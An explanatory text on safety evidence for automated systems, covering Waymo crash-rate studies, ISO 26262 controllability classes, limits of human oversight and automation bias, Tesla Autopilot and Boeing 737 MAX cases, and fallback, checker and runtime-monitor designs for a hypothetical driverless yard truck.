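The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read operators' accounts of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

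The two comparisons show almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but use different benchmarks. Waymo assumes that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues assume 1.49. For San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Teoh and colleagues do not adjust the human figure upward for unreported crashes or weight it by district, and they leave out Waymo crashes that seem too minor to report. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the method. In San Francisco, it is 90% with Waymo's figures and 76% with those of Teoh and colleagues.

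Results for smaller groups are less certain. For crashes with cyclists, Teoh and colleagues find a ratio of 1.19, but this is based on three crashes and has an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

### Empty cars and other criticisms

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect in crashes of driverless cars from several operators. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The remaining gap is also uncertain, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

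Jang compares the severity of crashes but does not estimate their frequency. In response to the objection, Waymo says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen by about as much as crashes that cause injuries.

The federal crash reports have other weaknesses. A tow is a poor sign of a severe crash, because operators tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found that only the robotaxi needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159. Operators also write the crash descriptions. A language model that classified crashes from these descriptions identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

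Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims because the data are inconsistent. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. Waymo's results therefore do not support claims about other companies' robotaxis.

Critics also question the comparison with an average driver. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a vehicle that crashes less often than average is not necessarily safe. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data for 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% below the rate for all drivers and 90% below the rate for the latest cars, a stricter benchmark. The age of the cars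 therefore explains little of the difference.

Professional drivers might be harder to beat. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Any such comparison would be sensitive to one or two cases, because Waymo has only about three serious crashes.

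### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, but that is too few miles to establish whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They also counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of being involved in none.

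Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appears to have been the robotaxi's fault. They happened in San Francisco in January 2025, in Arizona later that year, and in Dallas in August 2026. Only the first two fall within the 271.3 million miles.

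Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, regardless of fault. If Waymo had only two, the chance of human drivers doing as well or better is about 6%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, and the estimate is rough because the IIHS rate comes from earlier years and is not weighted towards Waymo's routes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, puts the distance needed at a billion miles.

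Serious injuries could serve as an early indicator of deaths, but only if the ratio between them is similar for robotaxis and human drivers. Together, the two human benchmarks suggest that about one in ten of human drivers' crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. For Waymo, the figure may be two out of about three. Waymo's numbers are too small to give a reliable ratio, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

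Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations begin with crashes that people caused, so they exclude any new kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

### Software updates and changed surroundings

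A driving record is direct evidence only for the software and surroundings that produced it. If the yard updates its detector every three months, each version runs for 36,500 hours. If a version has no failures in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 82 failures per million hours. Adding the hours of earlier versions would lower the bound, but the operator would have to assume that no update had made the detector worse.

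Waymo pools miles from different software releases because smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. The published rates therefore average over past versions, although most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. The company assesses each new release separately against its own acceptance criteria. Salako and Muhammad mention methods for reusing evidence after a change, which require assumptions, such as that the change improved reliability. They also describe staged deployment, in which a clean record supports predictions only for a limited further period and the operator expands the deployment as evidence accumulates.

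Accident rates measured in one place may not apply in another, even if the software stays the same. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow.

Waymo's cars later had trouble on freeways. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a news report from Bosnia, says that Waymo cars near San Francisco had driven into work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo suspended freeway service everywhere. The low injury rate on city streets did not show that the cars could handle freeway work zones and roadblocks.

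The same problem would arise if the yard added a night shift. The trucks might meet fewer people at night, but the detector might miss a larger share of them in the dark. The operator would need to measure both rates again and could not count the failure-free daytime hours as evidence about the night.

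## Human control when something goes wrong

If the yard's camera and scanner both fail to detect a worker, he may still avoid the accident by jumping clear, or a supervisor watching on a screen may stop the truck. Both reactions count towards controllability, which engineers usually have to estimate before anyone has used the product.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

The vocabulary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines controllability as how well the people involved can prevent a particular harm by reacting in time, sometimes with outside help. These people can include the driver, the passengers and anyone near the vehicle, so a yard worker on foot counts. The standard has four classes of controllability.

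| Class | Description | Drivers or other people involved who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

A higher number means less control. The yard's camera misses about 18 people a year. If their own reactions were the only protection and 99% of them got out of the way, one person would be hurt every five or six years. If only 90% did, almost two people would be hurt every year.

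Ellims and Monkhouse (2018) explain in *Agonising Over ASILS* that controllability is the main factor a component's designer can influence, because the speed and geometry of a crash largely determine its severity, and exposure depends on how people use the vehicle. Controllability estimates are also difficult to support with evidence, as they found when they rated faults in an electric motor that their employer builds into car wheels.

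The US Federal Transit Administration notes that the controllability rating in ISO 26262 presumes a driver who is fit to drive and properly trained, which for a city bus includes having a commercial licence. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the controllability classes cannot apply directly to vehicles without a driver. However, it quotes the definition of controllability as referring to "the driver", while the standard refers to the persons involved. People outside the vehicle can still react, and the paper proposes measuring how well they can predict the vehicle's next move. In the yard, a truck that always slows down before turning is easier for a worker to avoid than one that turns without warning.

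Removing the driver also affects parts that have no role in automation. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) points out that such parts fail in the same ways in any car but must meet stricter requirements in an automated one. ISO has marked the 2018 vocabulary for revision and has a draft of the next edition.

### Oversight, off switches and controllable AI

Human oversight is an arrangement in which someone watches a system, reviews its output and has the authority to correct it. The yard has oversight once a supervisor is at the screen, even if he could never react in time. An off switch is only a means of intervening. Even if it works every time it is pressed, that doesn't show how often the supervisor will press it soon enough.

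The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) uses "controllability" more broadly, to mean a property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. The term covers observing the system's state, moving it to another state, and handing over control, including the resources the handover takes. The agent can be another computer, and the intervention need not be meant to prevent harm. ISO/IEC relates "user controllability" in its quality model for AI to this wider meaning.

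A truck is controllable under TS 8200 if the dispatching software can redirect it at any moment. But if a worker has half a second to jump out of the truck's way, the event may still belong in C3.

### How many people a test needs

Engineers can test controllability by exposing people to a simulated failure and counting how many avoid the harm. If a share p of all drivers can do so, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. As with failure-free hours, 95% confidence that the true share exceeds p requires this chance to be no more than 5%, so the number of people needed is

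n = ln 0.05 / ln p.

| Share to demonstrate | People needed with no failures | People needed with one failure | Chance of no failures if the true share is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 32 | 82% |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5% |

The code of practice for driver-assistance systems from the European project RESPONSE accepts 20 successes in 20 valid trials as sufficient for C2. This class requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the function, but that result shows only that at least about 86% can, at 95% confidence. A function that exactly 90% of drivers can control would pass such a test 12% of the time.

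Demonstrating C1 is rarely practical. The test requires 299 people to control the function without a single failure. A function that exactly 99% of drivers can control would almost always fail this test, and even one that 99.9% can control would fail about a quarter of the time. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the test after changing the design, unless it could show that the old results still applied.

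Engineers often rely on expert judgement to separate controllability classes C1 and C2. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015), expert motorcyclists rated failures on real motorcycles. They gave similar ratings, and all of them chose C0 for unintended slowing in a turn. Their agreement shows that the method is consistent, but not that an ordinary rider would cope as well.

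The choice of participants matters as much as their number. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) had 102 participants, all university students, with an average age of 23. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driving systems that fail silently, recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) had 24 participants aged 23 to 36 from a university community, and treats its results as preliminary for that reason. None of these studies was designed to assign a controllability class. If every participant had avoided an accident, the samples would show that at least 97%, 94% and 88%, respectively, of people like those tested could do so.

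EUCAR (2022), the research council of Europe's car makers, asks for a representative sample in its code of practice for automated driving. It also asks whether older drivers and drivers with a sudden medical problem could stay in control after a failure.

### Five premises

A person can step in only if they notice the failure, understand it, have time to act, have the means to act, and have kept the necessary skill. If each of these five conditions held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, the person would succeed in only 77%, which is C3. To reach 90% overall, each would have to hold in about 98% of cases.

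### Noticing the failure

People are poor at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

The yard's supervisor is watching for a much rarer error, since the camera misses a person in only 1 of every 10,000 encounters. He would go about 20 days between misses, and longer with a better detector. People are also more likely to look away during long quiet periods, as the safety driver did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

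A warning helps only if the machine detects its own failure. A detector that misses a person usually registers no sign of them, so it cannot trigger a warning. The supervisor would need an alert from a different source, such as the scanner.

### Understanding what is wrong

Drivers supervising an automated system can look at a danger without recognising that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable assistance system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the system would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

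Specialists can make a similar mistake by accepting a computer's suggestions too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

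| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study compares cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without suggestions. The proportion of wrong suggestions was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Still, a hospital could not count on these radiologists to catch most of the system's errors.

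### Having enough time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to resume control. The average take-over time was 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a take-over in the experiment. They took longer if they had been using a handheld device.

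A controllability class depends on the slowest drivers, so the average take-over time is not enough to assign one. Suppose a group's take-over times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. One driver in ten would need more than 4 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 5.8 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 90 m in 2.7 seconds and over 190 m in 5.8 seconds.

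People who respond quickly may also respond poorly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A test that records only when the driver touches the brake would miss the worse handling.

Human control also depends on the type of failure. Ellims and Monkhouse report braking reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds. They attribute the fastest to learned reflexes, such as braking when the lights of the car ahead turn red. Few drivers have a reflex for an emergency they have never faced, and after the first half second their behaviour is hard to predict.

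### Having the means to act

A person who understands the danger in time still needs a control that works. EUCAR asks whether the driver can take back control at any moment and whether the necessary action is intuitive. It also warns that a driver could switch off the automation by accident while doing something else.

Suppose the video from the yard reaches the supervisor half a second late, and he takes 1 second to recognise the danger and another to select the right truck and press stop. At 5 m/s, the truck travels 12.5 m before its brakes begin to act, so a button on the supervisor's desk would not protect a worker 12 m ahead. An emergency button on the truck would not help the worker either, because he would have to reach the truck first.

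Stopping can cause harm. Passengers on a city bus often stand and wear no seat belts, so the Federal Transit Administration calls for limits on how hard an automated bus may brake. A bus driver can check on passengers in the interior mirror before deciding how hard to brake, but a remote supervisor with only a forward camera could not see them.

### Keeping the skill

Automation can take away the practice that people need when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors still did some examinations without the software, and the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months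 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A loss of skill would explain this result, but the study does not establish it. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Including the 734 examinations done with the software, the total rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, and a heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years, though it may be long enough to lose the habit of searching carefully.

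People who rely on automation keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, despite long reliance on the autopilot. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures, skills they would need to decide when to take over. EUCAR asks manufacturers to keep checking for lost skills, misuse and excessive trust after a product goes on sale, since a test with new users cannot reveal them.

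### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

Evidence from public roads comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its investigation EA22-002 examined Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes that had happened by August 2023. It excluded about half because the data were insufficient, another road user was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use or not relevant. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

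- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering assistance.

In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of these for at least 10, so lack of time was not the main problem. Most of the drivers whose data NHTSA could analyse braked or steered late or not at all. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla's weak checks on driver attention did not suit a system that drivers could use so freely.

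The 956 crashes do not provide an accident rate. Tesla mainly learns of crashes in which an airbag deploys, about 18% of police-reported crashes, and NHTSA lacked the mileage data for a fair comparison with unassisted driving. NHTSA also examined only failures of supervision that ended in a crash, so it could not tell how often drivers had stepped in successfully.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and used a software update to add more prominent warnings and more checks on driver attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA soon identified 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

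Later investigations concern a more capable Tesla system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025 after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes. These are NHTSA's reasons for investigating, not its conclusions, but they raise the same question of whether drivers notice an error in time to correct it.

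### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, without machine learning, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

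In aviation, analysts include the crew's expected response when they rate the severity of a failure, instead of using a separate controllability class. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the resulting movement. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic.

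The simulator tests used for the rating left out much of what a real crew would face. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had moved the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, the sensor also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to find the cause amid several alarms, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

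The day before the first crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail surface. The crew in the second crash used the same switches, but at high speed the forces on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn, and they later switched the motor back on. They had trouble physically controlling the aircraft as well as understanding what was happening.

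If the hazard had been rated catastrophic, aviation's single-failure rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor. Assumptions about how pilots would respond therefore helped justify leaving out a technical safeguard. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot move the tail surface further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

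Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversight must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies;
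- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

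These provisions cover whether people can notice a problem, understand it and have the means to act. But Article 14 sets no reaction time or success rate, so a provider could install a stop button without measuring how many people press it in time. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, the drivers knew they had to supervise, and 28% still crashed. The Federal Transit Administration similarly suggests that, with bus drivers, engineered safeguards may reduce risk more effectively than further training.

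### Where supervision reduces harm

Trained people with a narrow task can prevent many accidents. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's automated cars drove with trained operators and 65,000 miles that they drove without anyone at the wheel. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, some of them very minor. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts. If the simulations are right, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%.

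Waymo had to model how other road users would have reacted, so the figure is an estimate. Its operators were also professionals watching one car each, unlike a private driver or a supervisor with 50 trucks. A success rate of 62% would still be C3, but it could prevent more than half of the harm. This low controllability rating means that engineers should not rely on the person alone, but it does not justify removing the person.

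Designers can also make systems fail in ways that people handle well. Ellims and Monkhouse deliberately caused motor faults that pulled a test car to one side, as a gust of wind would. In 89 runs, drivers generally corrected the steering by reflex within half a second, and the size of the fault made no clear difference to their reaction time. Earlier research had found that drivers lose control when a car unexpectedly turns faster than a certain rate, which one study put at about 2.5 degrees a second at 150 km/h. Engineers can use such a limit to cap the force that a faulty motor can apply.

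When the decision is less urgent, a product can reduce automation bias by making people think before they accept an AI suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such designs with 199 people, including one that had them decide for themselves first. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some. They gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, which could make such designs hard to sell.

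In a much larger trial of breast screening, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with a similar rate of false alarms. The trial had no group that relied on the software alone, so it does not isolate the radiologists' contribution. It does show that the automation bias in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment need not cancel out the benefit of a good system.

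The yard could use its supervisor in a similar way. The operator could have a truck stop whenever its camera and scanner disagree, and wait for him to inspect the pictures. He would then have a clear question and enough time to answer it, instead of having to watch 50 trucks for a miss that comes every 20 days. To keep him alert and in practice, the operator could stage disagreements and record how many he judges correctly.

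## Automatic fallback and independent safety functions

A driverless truck has nobody on board to take over, and the yard's supervisor may not be able to stop it before it reaches a worker. The truck therefore needs a fallback, an automatic action for when its main driving function fails or leaves its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of conditions engineers designed the truck for, such as daylight and speeds of up to 20 km/h. A fallback is meant to bring the truck to a minimal risk condition, a stable state of stopped or reduced operation, such as standing in a marked bay with the parking brake on. UN rules on automated driving also require a fallback.

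### From detection to a safe stop

Suppose a truck's camera goes dark while the truck is driving at 5 m/s towards a person 15 m away. The fallback has four steps.

| Step | In the truck | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A self-test finds that no new image has arrived | 0.2 s |
| Decision | The controller selects an emergency stop | 0.1 s |
| Fallback manoeuvre | The brakes take 0.3 s to act, then stop the truck at 2.5 m/s² | 2.3 s |
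| Minimal risk condition | The truck stands still with its brakes on | Reached after 2.6 s |

ISO 26262 requires this sequence to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism reacts. The truck would reach the person in 3 seconds, so the fallback finishes with 0.4 seconds to spare.

A camera that freezes on an old picture is harder to detect than one that goes dark. If the self-test needs 2 seconds to detect this, the truck travels 12 m before its brakes act and another 5 m while braking, so it hits the person. If the camera works but the network misses the person, the self-test finds no fault.

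### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational designs

Shinde and colleagues classify fallbacks by what the vehicle can still do afterwards. A fail-safe design brings the vehicle to a controlled standstill. A fail-degraded design keeps it driving with restrictions, for example until it reaches the roadside. A fail-operational design has enough redundancy for the vehicle to continue at full performance.

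A yard truck that loses its camera could stop where it is (fail-safe), drive slowly to a bay using only the scanner (fail-degraded), or keep operating with a second camera and computer (fail-operational). Stopping is the cheapest option and suits a yard where a stationary truck is mostly a nuisance, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

One vehicle can combine several of these designs. A filing by Cruise (2024), a now-closed robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, describes five degraded states.

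| State | What the car has lost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Nothing that affects driving | Finishes the shift |
| DS2 | Part of a safety system, within tolerance | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | Enough performance to put safe driving at risk | Pulls over at the roadside |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving function | Uses a secondary system to slow down and steer clear of places such as junctions |
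| DS5 | All of the main driving function | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more capability the car has lost, the fewer places it can stop. A car in DS5 may stop in fast traffic, which is the best it can do but may still be dangerous.

### A complex function with a simple checker

Engineers cannot test a learned driving function in every situation, but they can restrict what it is able to do. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential way to do this in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

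- A complex controller performs well but is too complicated to verify.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe.
- A decision module passes on the complex controller's commands only while the simple controller could still recover from the result.

The decision module has to switch before recovery becomes impossible. For a truck approaching a stationary person, the camera-based software may stay in charge while

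d > v(t + Δ) + v² / (2a),

where d is the distance to the person, v the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, Δ the time between checks and a the braking deceleration. With a 0.3-second delay, ten checks a second and braking at 2.5 m/s², a truck at 5 m/s has to start braking when the person is 7 m away. If the person might walk towards the truck, the limit has to be larger.

The formula also sets a top speed. If the scanner can reliably measure dark clothing only up to 10 m away, the truck must not exceed 6.1 m/s (22 km/h), even if its camera has a longer range.

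A doer/checker design is similar, but the checker doesn't need to be able to drive. The doer, usually the complex function, proposes an action. The checker compares the action with a rule and either allows it or triggers a stop. In the yard, the camera detector and route software are the doer, and the scanner with its braking rule is the checker.

This greatly reduces what engineers have to verify, because the braking rule fits on one line, while a neural network may have millions of adjustable values. But the checker needs a separate source of information. If it took people's positions from the camera detector, it would approve driving into anyone the detector had missed. Although it is simple to check a route against a list of people, checking that nobody is missing from the list is about as hard as detecting people.

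The yard's scanner avoids this problem by measuring distance without recognising objects, but it also stops the truck for a flapping plastic sheet. It protects only the area it covers, so it would not help the worker lying under the truck.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a learned component during operation and can reject its output or trigger a fallback. Some monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. One method compares a neural network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms.

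False alarms can outnumber correct ones because unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 produces an unfamiliar image, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of ordinary ones. The yard would have about 17 correct alarms a year and more than 9,000 false ones, or roughly one every two days for each truck. Slowing to walking pace at every alarm might be acceptable, but an emergency stop would endanger loads and anyone following.

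The network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, such as one of a person in a new colour of jacket, and still miss a person in an ordinary scene. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, point out that detectors of unfamiliar inputs depend on the model and data set and cannot guarantee that a system meets a particular safety requirement.

A monitor can check a neural network's output against a rule. Engineers write the rule in a formal language, and a program turns it into monitoring code. In one test, the rule required a network to detect any pedestrian up to 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the computing time that the network needed.

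Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 made difficult by rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (94%). In one run, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished at close range. The monitor missed two failures because the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that mistake.

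Because the test included only 31 failures, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate has an upper limit of 3.6%. If each run were comparable to one encounter in the yard, that limit would allow 18 false alarms a day. The test also does not show how the monitor would perform with real cameras, or how it could flag a kneeling worker who never appeared in the network's output because the network had not detected them.

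### When two safeguards fail together

The yard's camera misses about 18 people a year, and the laser scanner is meant to detect them. If the scanner fails in 1 of 100 encounters regardless of what the camera does, both fail about 0.18 times a year. But if it fails in 1 of 5 encounters where the camera fails, both fail about 3.7 times a year. If 1 in 20 of these double failures causes an injury, the yard would have one injury about every 110 years in the first case and one every five and a half years in the second.

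Separate tests of the camera and the scanner would not reveal the difference, as the figures for a million encounters show.

| In a million encounters | Independent failures | Partly shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the person | 100 | 100 |
| Scanner misses the person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both miss the person | 1 | 20 |

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards. Engineers often describe the problem with a factor β, the share of failures that have a shared cause. If the scanner otherwise fails with probability p, its chance of failing when the camera has failed is

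β + (1 − β)p.

If p is 1 in 100, a chance of 1 in 5 means that about 19% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the scanner. Making the scanner ten times as reliable in all other situations would then only lower the chance from 20% to about 19%.

Spray on a wet evening could be such a cause, since it can blur the camera image and scatter the laser beam. Both devices might also share a power supply or a mounting bracket that a collision can bend, and both might get dirty if the same cleaner forgets to wipe them. A mistake in a software update that changes the settings of both devices can disable both. The truck's brakes are a shared weakness too, because neither device can stop the truck without them.

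It takes a long time to show from operating records that the scanner and camera fail independently. If the scanner caught all of the camera's 18 misses in a year, the yard could claim with 95% confidence only that the scanner fails in fewer than about 15% of such cases. To show that it fails in fewer than 1%, the yard would need 299 camera misses without a scanner failure, which would take over 16 years. Engineers can speed this up by placing dummies in spray, fog and low sun and testing both devices together. They also have to check the wiring, software and maintenance for shared causes of failure, because tests in bad weather will not reveal causes such as a shared fuse.

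### The transferability proposal

In ISO 26262, controllability depends on how people react, so a fallback does not directly improve the controllability rating. In June 2026, Shinde and colleagues proposed adding "transferability", a vehicle's ability to hand over safely from its main driving function to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition within the fault-tolerant time interval. The handover must not create new hazards for passengers or other road users. Transferability has four classes and, as with controllability, a higher class number is worse.

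| Class | Fallback | Example of the final position |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Seamless and fully redundant | Consistently the intended minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | Hard shoulder or other safe place |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain | Controlled stop in the lane |
| T3 | None defined or achievable | Undefined or unacceptable |

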